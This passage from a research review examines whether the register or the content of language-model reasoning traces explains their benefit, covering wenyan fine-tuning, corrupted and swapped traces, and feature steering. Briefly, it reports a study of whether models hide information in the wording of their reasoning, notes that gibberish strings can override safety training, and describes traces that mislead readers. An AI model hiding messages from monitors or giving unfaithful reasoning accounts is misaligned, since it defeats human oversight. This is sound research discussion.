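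The register account predicts a clearly positive average over many questions, while the content account predicts one close to zero.

Length is hard to hold constant when the register changes, because some registers are wordier than others. Two versions with the same number of words may also differ in tokens. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gives a common word one token and splits rare words and misspellings into several. A casual version full of misspellings can therefore give the model more forward passes than a textbook version with the same number of words.

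As with dots, a model may do badly with a register only because the register is unfamiliar, so the drop in performance would not be evidence that textbook language is special.

The experimenter also needs a way to change the register. Prompting alone is unreliable, because reasoning models often fail to follow instructions about how to write their traces, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports. The experimenter can instead train the model on a different register, force the opening words of its trace, or steer its activations.

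### Classical Chinese under a token limit

In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with four billion parameters, on traces in Classical Chinese, or wenyan. This written language of premodern China is much terser than modern Chinese. To produce the traces, they had a large Qwen model rewrite the reasoning in 10,000 modern-Chinese traces from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model had to keep the order of the steps and leave every number, formula and technical term unchanged. The average trace shrank from 1,458 characters to 421.

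Shorter traces might help regardless of register, so Li and Zhou added a control. They had the same large model rewrite the same traces in concise modern Chinese, then fine-tuned a second copy of the small model on those rewrites and a third on the original long traces. They tested the models on 588 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering 14 subjects, with a limit on how many tokens the model could write. The table gives accuracy in percent.

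| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4 | 32.3 | 50.9 | 58.8 |
| Original, with a prompt to be concise | 13.4 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
| Trained on long modern Chinese | 37.1 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Trained on compact modern Chinese | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Trained on wenyan | 52.9 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.6 |

At the tightest limit, training on wenyan raised accuracy by 41.5 percentage points and training on compact modern Chinese raised it by 40.8. The register therefore accounts for 0.7 points, or about four of the 588 questions.

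The original model did so badly at this limit because it ran out of tokens. It left 87.5% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7.5% for the wenyan model and 3.1% for the compact one. With 6,144 tokens it still left 14.3% unanswered, yet it had the highest score of any model in the table. So the short traces helped because they fit within the limit, but the original model's long traces worked better when it had enough tokens. The short traces were still better than none, since a sister model that answers without a trace scored about 41% at every limit.

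Wenyan did keep a small lead over compact modern Chinese, between 0.7 and 2.4 points. It also led at every token limit on two other collections of Chinese exam questions, C-Eval and AGIEval. Wenyan was therefore ahead in all twelve comparisons, but they all involve the same two trained models, so they are far from independent. At 6,144 tokens, the lead on the main test amounts to 13 questions, and Li and Zhou call it modest.

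If the lead is real, it need not come from the register, because the wenyan model also wrote longer traces, averaging 394 to 468 tokens against the compact model's 255 to 274. The longer traces may have contained more checking. In an example that Li and Zhou print, both models derive the formula for escape velocity, v = √(2GM/R), and find it among the ten options. The compact trace stops there, while the wenyan trace goes on to give a reason for rejecting nearly every other option. Wang and Reid found that extra tokens helped when they contained checks, and that may have happened here too. The rewriting instructions could have caused the difference between the traces, since only those for the compact version included a request to use as few characters as possible.

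The lead also depended on which model did the rewriting. When MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the wenyan traces, the resulting model scored between 49.1% and 51.0%, below the compact control at every token limit. The lead also varied by subject. With 6,144 tokens, the main wenyan model scored 10 points higher than the control on law and 12.5 points lower on psychology, though each difference amounts to five questions.

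### Keeping the steps and changing the words

Another variant in Li and Zhou's appendix comes closer to the ideal test. They asked for wenyan rewrites that kept the number of steps and the level of detail and were only slightly shorter than the originals. With 6,144 tokens, the model trained on these rewrites scored 53.4%, compared with 53.7% for the model trained on the modern-Chinese originals. On C-Eval, the scores were 72.8% and 73.0%. Changing the register while keeping the steps nearly the same hardly changed accuracy.

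The traces probably still differed in length. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, this wenyan model was ten points ahead of the one trained on the originals, which suggests that its traces were shorter. But the gap closed at the highest limit, where length should matter least.

A wenyan trace is still an orderly derivation, with "if" and "therefore" in classical form and the formulas unchanged. In Biber and Conrad's terms, the situation is the same, since somebody is still showing how to reach an answer. The result counts against the idea that a model needs the familiar wording of modern textbooks, but it has less bearing on whether explanation in general is especially useful to a model.

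In 2025, researchers ran a similar test on English traces to find out whether a reasoning model hides information in its choice of wording, for instance by using a numbered list for one thing and bullet points for another. They took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the base model, which had no reasoning training, on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two versions did about equally well on MATH problems. A smaller base model did poorly when trained on empty traces or on traces that only counted to 3,000.

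The paraphrases were slightly drier and more uniform than the original traces, which were chatty in places, with remarks such as "OK so" and admissions of overcomplicating things. Losing the chattiness barely affected performance, so those remarks probably weren't contributing much.

Lanham and colleagues reworded traces after the model had written them, so the model had to work with somebody else's text. Training on paraphrases avoids this problem because the model learns to write that way itself. The difference can be large. In an exploratory test, asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points, even before any paraphrasing. If the experimenters had paraphrased each block as the model wrote it and looked only at the final score, they might have blamed the paraphrasing for a loss caused by the blocks.

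### Thinking in another language

Changing the language of a trace alters its words far more than paraphrasing it does. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, translated hard mathematics and science questions into ten languages, from Spanish to Telugu, and instructed six open reasoning models to reason in a specified language. The models often used a different one. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always reasoned in English when instructed to use French, and mostly in Chinese when instructed to use Japanese.

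Qi and colleagues then began the trace with a sentence, in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language, and let the model continue. The table shows the effect on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, averaged over eleven languages including English. "Match" is the percentage of traces in the requested language.

| Model | Match, instruction only | Match, forced opening | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, forced opening |
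|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 49.0 | 86.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 48.5 | 90.7 | 17.4 | 8.3 |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 40.9 | 95.9 | 27.2 | 14.4 |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6 | 84.1 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

Every model lost between a third and just over half of its accuracy. All six also did worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MGSM, a set of easier word problems, the losses were smaller, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 model gained 1.5 points. That model already used the requested language in 94% of its MGSM traces, so the forced opening had little left to change.

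These losses are much bigger than any in the wenyan experiment, but they don't isolate register. A solution in Swahili can be as textbook-like as one in English, but the amount of training the model has had differs between languages. When the 32-billion-parameter model abandoned the requested language on AIME, it nearly always switched to English or Chinese, the main languages of its training data. It was also more accurate when it reasoned in English, even about questions in other languages. Tokenisation may add to the problem, since tokenisers tend to split less common languages into smaller pieces, so the same steps take more tokens. The steps themselves may also get worse, because the model writes a new trace in each language.

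Both main accounts can explain the result. On the register account, worked solutions in Telugu are rare in the training data, so Telugu text does little to make a correct answer more likely. On the content account, the model makes more mistakes in the intermediate steps when it has to write them in Telugu. Comparing final accuracy can't distinguish the two accounts, but comparing the steps in the two languages would help.

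Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language more often but remained less accurate. Li and Zhou's change of register reduced accuracy much less, perhaps because they gave their model 10,000 examples in a variety of Chinese that shares most of its characters with modern Chinese.

### When a model writes like another model

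A model can also lose accuracy when it stays in the same language and only takes on another model's habits. In 2026 experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on a different model's replies to everyday chat requests unrelated to the later tests. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that require long working, with larger losses on harder problems.

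Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the damage doesn't seem to come only from learning to imitate a weaker model. It also didn't depend much on how surprising the new text was to the model being trained. Lists of random-looking numbers from another model were more surprising than that model's chat replies, but training on them did much less harm.

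The researchers concluded that training had pushed the models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which they used badly. Qwen models, for example, normally set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but stopped after training on replies from a small Llama model. Two results support this reasoning-style hypothesis. A little further training on chat replies the model had written before the change usually restored most of its mathematical performance. Starting an answer with a few words from the original model also helped. Neither remedy taught the model any mathematics, so it must still have had the ability.

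The effect of a model's writing on how well it solves problems could fit either the register account or the content account, because "reasoning style" in this hypothesis covers more than register. It includes how a model divides up a problem, which quantities it writes down and when it checks them. A Qwen model that copies Llama's manner may also copy its habit of skipping steps, and the content account would then predict the same loss.

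One control partly separates register from a model's habits of working. The researchers had models answer the chat requests in the voice of a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate replies. This training did little or no harm to their mathematics. A pirate's voice is very different from a textbook's, but each model wrote its own replies, so they presumably kept its usual way of working. If the voice carried over into the mathematics, then a large change of register did far less harm than a switch to another model's habits.

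The same hypothesis may explain why training on long modern-Chinese traces lowered the accuracy of Li and Zhou's small model from 58.8% to 53.7% at the highest limit, even though the traces were in its usual language and register. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and the small model had learned to reason in its own way. All of Li and Zhou's fine-tuned models may have lost some accuracy for this reason, so it is fairer to judge the effect of wenyan against the other fine-tuned models than against the original.

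### A conversational register

A helpful register may come from conversation as well as from textbooks. Many reasoning models write as if several people were arguing, with questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this conversational form contributes to the models' accuracy. They used a language model to look for signs of conversation in traces for 8,262 problems. After adjusting for trace length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no reasoning training.

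Conversation could be a by-product of good reasoning, so Kim and colleagues also tried to induce it by steering the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they picked a feature that marks surprise or realisation and is active on words like "Oh!". About 66% of the texts in which it was active were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of other features.

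The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance, one way to make 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 such problems. Adding the surprise feature at every token raised this to 54.8%, and subtracting it reduced this to 23.8%.

Almost any disturbance might make a model abandon a bad approach, so Kim and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features. Random conversational features gave accuracy about 4 points higher than random non-conversational ones, and the surprise feature gave far higher accuracy than either. A conversational tone in general therefore seems to help somewhat, but most of the 28-point gain is specific to the surprise feature.

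Steering the feature also changed what the model did, adding nearly six checks against the target per trace, along with more backtracking and more intermediate goals. These behaviors help in Countdown, which is usually solved by trying a combination, seeing that it misses and trying another. Writing "Oh!" or "Wait" more often gives the model more chances to start another attempt. The steered traces differed from the unsteered ones in their steps as well as their register, so the experiment is far from the ideal test.

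To try to separate these effects, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which steering could affect accuracy either directly or through four behaviours: checking, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. The direct path had a coefficient of 0.228 and the indirect path 0.066, so the four behaviours accounted for a little over a fifth of the total effect. The rest could reflect something other than conversational style, because the direct path includes any effect that did not show up in another language model's counts of those behaviours. For example, two traces can contain the same number of checks while one of them tries more promising combinations, and the resulting difference in accuracy would count as part of the direct effect.

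Before reinforcement learning, they also trained each of several small models on worked examples written either as dialogues between several characters or as monologues. The problems and correct answers were the same in both formats. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, a Qwen model that had started with dialogues solved about 38% of problems, and one that had started with monologues solved 28%. The gap was wider for a Llama model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

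Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure itself drives the improvement, but the dialogues and monologues didn't contain the same steps. When one character objects and another replies, the text gains a check or a second method that a monologue going straight to the answer lacks. A fairer comparison would give the monologue the same false starts and corrections in a single voice. A copy of Qwen that skipped the dialogues and started with reinforcement learning also caught up eventually, though it developed some of the same conversational habits.

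The steered model moved away from the smooth exposition of a textbook and got better. Whatever the explanation, this result fits poorly with the version of the register account that credits textbooks and worked solutions.

### "First" and "therefore" without a calculation

The most direct way to test explanatory phrases is to keep them and remove the reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) included such a pseudo-trace as a control in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They were looking for features that become active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening one such feature at the first token alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, although the prompt asked for an answer without explanation. A step-by-step prompt gave 79.3%.

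In one example, the nudge makes "Let", as in "Let's", the most likely first token, in place of the dollar signs and numbers that would start an answer. The average output grew from 17 tokens to 83, so the model was writing out its working again. One word in the right register can evidently start a solution, but the gain came with the working that followed.

He and colleagues worried that the feature might only track phrases typical of explanations. For the pseudo-trace, they told the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", to do no calculation or intermediate reasoning, and then to answer. The feature was less active with this prompt than when the model answered directly. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering", which don't mention steps, made the feature much more active. They concluded that the feature reflects reasoning and not the surface form of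 the text.

This is good evidence about the feature but weaker evidence about the phrases. The comparison measures how active the feature was, while the register account makes a prediction about accuracy. The feature is also most active in the first few tokens and fades before the model has written many of the phrases. Its low activity may be a result of the instruction not to reason. To test the register account, He and colleagues would need to compare the accuracy of pseudo-traces with that of direct answers, on questions the model can't solve in one pass.

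Among step-by-step answers, the feature's activity had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.02), so it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning either. He and colleagues call the feature a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. On that reading, a cue in the prompt or the first word puts the model into the mode, as the register account suggests, but whether the answer is right depends on what the model then writes.

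They also ran the experiment in reverse, suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task, although the GSM8K traces got slightly longer, from 421 tokens to 479. Long output is therefore not enough to produce the gain, which counts against explaining it purely by extra computation. But 12.1% is far below the 34.5% that the same model scores when it answers GSM8K questions directly. If suppression had only cancelled the benefit of the trace, accuracy should have fallen to about 34.5%, so it probably damaged the model's handling of the problem as well.

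On GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 21.7% with suppression. He and colleagues take this as a sign that step-by-step reasoning helps little on such questions, but truncation is a more likely explanation. The unsuppressed traces averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, as they would if a limit of about 512 had cut most of them off, and their 18.8% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model distilled from R1 produced traces of about 3,600 tokens on the same questions, and step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%.

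## Training models on the form of reasoning without its content

Fine-tuning gives experimenters more control over form than steering or prompting does, because they choose every reasoning trace the model learns from. If training on traces helps because of how they look, a model trained on traces that look right but are wrong should improve about as much as one trained on sound traces. Several studies report results close to this, though the portion of each trace they corrupted ranges from the last line to the whole trace.

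### Traces with a wrong answer at the end

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) first studied the style of reasoning models by searching 16,710 successful DeepSeek-R1 traces for "pivots", phrases that mark a change of direction. They sorted the pivots into four types: realisation ("Wait"), verification ("Let me check"), exploration ("What if") and integration ("Now I see how"). Integration, the most common type, also includes plain "Therefore". The average trace had 93.5 pivots, and 96.1% of traces had at least three of the types. They add that failed traces often lack this variety, but their counts cover only successful ones.

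They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, imitate the style. Their prompt listed the pivots and told the model to frame the problem, explore, verify and synthesise, going back as often as needed. They kept 18,242 traces that reached the right answer and fine-tuned three models on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of R1's traces, on the imitations with the final answer replaced by a wrong one (for example, 9.11 instead of 9.9), and on questions and answers with no trace. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

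| Model | Before training | R1's traces | GPT-4o's imitations | Imitations, wrong answer | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral, 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

The imitations did nearly as well as the originals for the two smaller models. But they had more than the style of R1's traces, because the prompt asked GPT-4o to check its intermediate results and the filter removed every trace with a wrong final answer. Even the wrong-answer traces are sound until the last line, which is why Lippmann and Yang say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. Making that line wrong removed 48% to 59% of the gain.

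In *Shape of Thought* (2025), the wrong answers were genuine mistakes by more capable models. Training on these failed traces improved models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and Countdown, often more than correct solutions written by people did. The paper offers two explanations. Failed traces often contain correct steps that a model can learn from, as when a solution to the pen problem correctly gets 36 but then makes a subtraction error. Text from a language model is also closer to what the student model would write, which makes it easier to learn. The paper tested the second explanation by having a language model paraphrase the human solutions, and reports that this made them better training material.

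*The Quality-Utility Paradox* points to the same conclusion. Solutions that a stronger model had written or polished got higher quality ratings, but small models learned less from them than from their own correct solutions. This disadvantage disappeared when the stronger model repaired the logic but kept the small model's reasoning style. These results are consistent with the reasoning-style hypothesis in that style clearly matters, but the style that helps is the small model's own rather than a textbook's.

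### Wrong numbers and steps out of order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and damaged them in various ways. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy, % |
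|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with "wait", "but" and similar words removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

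Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Their test with random digits is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because random errors are easy to average out. If each digit has a 70% chance of being swapped for a random one from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A model that learns these frequencies still gives the right digit about five times the probability of any wrong one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't learn from them which digit is right. Accuracy then collapsed, although the words, the layout and the order of the steps were all intact. The collapse probably exaggerates the importance of correct working, since a model trained this way may also put random digits in its answers.

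A model trained on traces with shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, and referred to calculations it had never made. A model trained on traces with steps taken from other traces would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". These models wrote long responses with many reasoning phrases. After training on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted, the model used such phrases 45 times as often as before, but its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.5%.

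The surface features of long reasoning brought no gain once the steps stopped following from one another. Li and colleagues count the connection between steps as structure, but whether a step can use an earlier result depends on what both steps contain. Serial computation needs that connection, so the finding fits the content account better than the paper's subtitle ("Structure, not content, is what matters!") suggests. Another of their comparisons is hard to explain on the register account. Fine-tuning the same model on short, orderly solutions from a public dataset lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%.

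In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten step-by-step solutions. After 20 passes over them, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. Five different random sets of ten gave almost the same results. The researchers then corrupted the examples.

| Ten examples with | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
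| Wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Disrupted order of steps | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 8.3 |

All the step-by-step versions beat the untrained model on average, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned a format. But mismatched solutions lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.2% to 48.4%, and disrupted steps didn't change the score on a set of college problems. Some of the gain may also come from layout, if the untrained model was losing marks because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Cheng and colleagues found that layout accounted for some of the gain from examples in prompts. The ten examples in the last row taught the model to answer at once, and it then did far worse than with no training. That result is better evidence for the value of working through a problem than for the value of format.

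### Solving one maze with another maze's trace

With natural language it is hard to say whether a trace is valid, since there is no agreed way to check one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided the problem by training models on the logs of a search algorithm. The task is to get from a start to a goal in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of which are walls. The algorithm, A*, gives each cell n that it might visit a score

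f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to its list, and stops when it reaches the goal. The log has one entry per operation. "create 4 7 c12 c9", for example, adds the cell at (4, 7), which is 12 steps from the start and at least 9 from the goal.

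The researchers trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. A program replayed every trace a model wrote and rejected it if it contained an illegal operation, such as entering a wall, or if the model's final path differed from the one the trace led to. For the swapped condition, they gave each maze the trace of another maze but kept the correct path as the answer. They did this for mazes without loops and for mazes with randomly placed walls, which can have loops.

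| Mazes | Training text | Correct paths, % | Valid traces among correct paths, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Path only | 10.0 | – |
| Without loops | Own trace, then path | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Without loops | Swapped trace, then path | 83.3 | 0 |
| Random walls | Own trace, then path | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace, then path | 89.1 | 0 |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote traces that didn't match the mazes they were given, usually starting from the wrong cell, and then gave the right path. The random-walls result held when the researchers repeated training from different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%). Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered once nearly all of them were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the training data matters more than correctness. They also stress that a correct path doesn't guarantee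 a valid trace. The 97.7% for mazes without loops is still a close association. But in about 8% of that model's responses across all the test mazes, the trace followed the rules of A* and the answer differed from the path in the trace.

This result is the hardest to explain under the content account, because a swapped trace has no information about the maze in question and still added 73 percentage points. It doesn't support the register account either. These models were trained only on mazes, so the trace couldn't evoke a textbook or any other kind of document.

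The irrelevant trace may help by allowing extra computation. A model can look for a path by joining short stretches into longer ones all over the grid at once, much as it can combine swaps in pairs, so ten rounds are enough for any path among 900 cells. Thousands of irrelevant tokens could provide room for this parallel computation, as dots do in Pfau and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, the benefit may come during training. A path alone gives the model little text to learn from, while another maze's trace has thousands of entries that show which cells are neighbours and how distance works, which is true of grids in general even though the entries are false for this maze. Asking the swapped model for a path without a trace would help to distinguish these explanations.

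An experiment in the paper's appendix changes how to interpret these results. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been pretrained on text, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A* log written in English sentences.

| Fine-tuning text | Same kind of maze, % | Mazes with long corridors, % | Open, cave-like mazes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
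| Correct trace, then path | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped trace, then path | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider this consistent with their main result, because the model trained on swapped traces far outperformed the untrained one. But the model trained on paths alone did too, and adding swapped traces brought no further improvement. Correct traces added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. So far, meaningless traces have been found to help only small models trained from scratch. In a pretrained model on the same task, only correct traces helped, and on cave-like mazes both correct and swapped traces reduced performance.

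### Whether to call these tokens thoughts

Several of the same researchers wrote a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They argue that calling traces "thoughts" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and sends research in unproductive directions. They dispute the belief that a person can read a trace and learn how the model got its answer. They accept that the tokens help the model, and they exempt tool calls, the commands a model sends to other programs, because those must mean something outside the model.

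They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA that makes success more likely:

P(solved | T + PA) > P(solved | T)

Training then teaches the model to produce a suitable PA for each task, and the PA doesn't have to make sense to people. Strings of gibberish can override a model's safety training, so text that is meaningless to a reader can still affect a model.

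In one of the group's studies, R1's traces were the best for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable of the kinds compared. In another, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept a wrong answer. A trace can mislead people in this way whether or not it was part of the model's computation. The group recommends ignoring the trace and checking the answer with an independent verifier, which is easy for a maze but harder where no verifier exists.

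Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing when they write that no theory causally connects the meaning of a trace to the solution. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof describes such a connection in a transformer that uses its own log to determine its next step. In experiments by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, patching a written step usually produced the answer that the new step implied. The position paper also dismisses Kim and colleagues' work on conversational traces as an analysis of text that establishes no direct link to the result, but that work included a steering intervention that doubled accuracy on Countdown.

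*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes the sceptical case more carefully. When models trained on valid traces for school mathematics answered familiar problems correctly, their traces were nearly always valid. This was less often true on problems harder than those in training. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only on how the quantities in the problem depend on each other. The paper warns, however, that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

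Kambhampati and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They say that intermediate tokens can have meaning for a reader, but "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning". The swapped mazes establish this, but it takes experiments on a particular model to tell whether one of its traces means what it appears to mean.

### Copying the length of a trace

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating long traces as a sign of hard thinking. In 2025, psychologists reported that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether this is still true of models trained by distillation. The title's first half is a Chinese saying about a man who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgot his own.

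Researchers compared trace lengths with human response times on arithmetic, logic, relational and everyday causal problems. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time. DeepSeek-R1 averaged r = 0.64. Six smaller models distilled from it averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation, though their accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. The distilled models wrote about as much as R1 overall, but the length of their traces varied differently from problem to problem.

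For the correlation to drop from 0.53 to 0.34, distillation must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a way that had little to do with how hard people found the problem. Hu and colleagues describe the students as stretching their old traces by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of difficulty, but that would leave the correlation unchanged because it adds the same amount, log 2.44, to the logarithm of every length. The factor comes from comparing whole models on average tokens per unit of accuracy, so it is weak evidence about single problems.

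They attribute R1's better match to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model of the same size, wasn't far behind at 0.56. R1 is also far larger than any of the students. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) argues that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence because it persisted when experimenters changed how much reasoning a model could do. This argument would be stronger if the change had affected the models' behaviour more; the paper calls the effects modest. It suggests that training gives a model a fixed sense of how difficult a problem is, and that trace length follows from that. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, trace length tracked difficulty closely on the familiar kind of maze but not at all on an unfamiliar kind.

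### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

A model that improves by 26 points in competition mathematics after seeing ten examples must have had most of the ability already. Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. Before fine-tuning, they let models attempt each Olympiad problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. After fine-tuning on long traces, the models did as well in one attempt as they had in 2 to 16 attempts before. But Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, gained little from the same fine-tuning.

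Lippmann and Yang's results contain another sign of this. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on GPT-4o's imitations, solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 5 with the same prompt. The Qwen model is very unlikely to have learned its extra ability from GPT-4o's mathematics.

Yang and colleagues also report that weak models fail to benefit from the ten examples, which would fit this explanation. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average rose only from 9.9% to 10.2%. But its scores on four of the six tests were the same to one decimal place before and after, so the training may not have changed what it wrote. The small maze models are the exception to the pattern. They began with random weights and had no skill to bring out, so the traces, swapped or not, must have helped them learn one.

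Even if training on form mostly brings out an existing ability, the model may still use the resulting traces to reach its answers. A model that had been answering too soon may learn from the examples to write out its working first.

### From small imitators to large reasoning models

Almost all of these experiments fine-tuned models of 32 billion parameters or fewer on fixed text. Larger models have less to gain from training on the form of reasoning, presumably because they can already produce it. For example, training on ten examples left Qwen2.5-Math-72B's average at 59.2%. Yang and colleagues point out that they didn't test reinforcement learning, which developers use to produce the strongest reasoning models.

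Reinforcement learning gives a model no text to copy, so imitating somebody's reasoning style can't explain R1-Zero's fivefold improvement on AIME. Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning rewards the steps that helped, while imitation gives filler and crucial steps equal weight. Kambhampati and colleagues disagree, because DeepSeek's method divides the reward for the final answer equally among all the tokens in an attempt, so it also reinforces useless steps in successful attempts. They consider this close to fine-tuning the model on its own successes.

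Valmeekam and colleagues tried this method on their maze models, rewarding only correct paths.

| Mazes | Earlier training | Correct paths, before → after, % | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Own traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped traces | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Random walls | Own traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
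| Random walls | Swapped traces | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

Rewarding correct answers did not make meaningless traces meaningful, and in one case it made mostly valid traces much less valid. The checker rejects a trace for one illegal entry among thousands, so a trace that fails may still be largely right. Even so, of the findings here, this one bears most directly on large reasoning models, whose developers also reward mainly the answer.

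How far this result extends to models rewarded for right answers depends on the task. Qwen3-8B learned to solve the familiar mazes almost perfectly from paths alone, so a mid-sized model can solve them without writing down anything useful. On such a task, the trace doesn't have to match the problem. Other problems have more dependent steps than the model's layers can handle. A trace about a different problem couldn't supply the missing intermediate results, so a model rewarded for right answers would have to keep writing those results in some form, though not necessarily one that people can read.

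## What training corpora show about where traces come from

Fine-tuning on traces seems mostly to bring out an ability that a model already has. The model would have acquired it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. The pretraining corpus can contain trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. To find where reasoning traces come from, researchers have searched such corpora for text that resembles a trace, estimated which documents made a particular output more likely, and trained models on selected kinds of text to compare the results.

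### Forum threads and "aha" phrases

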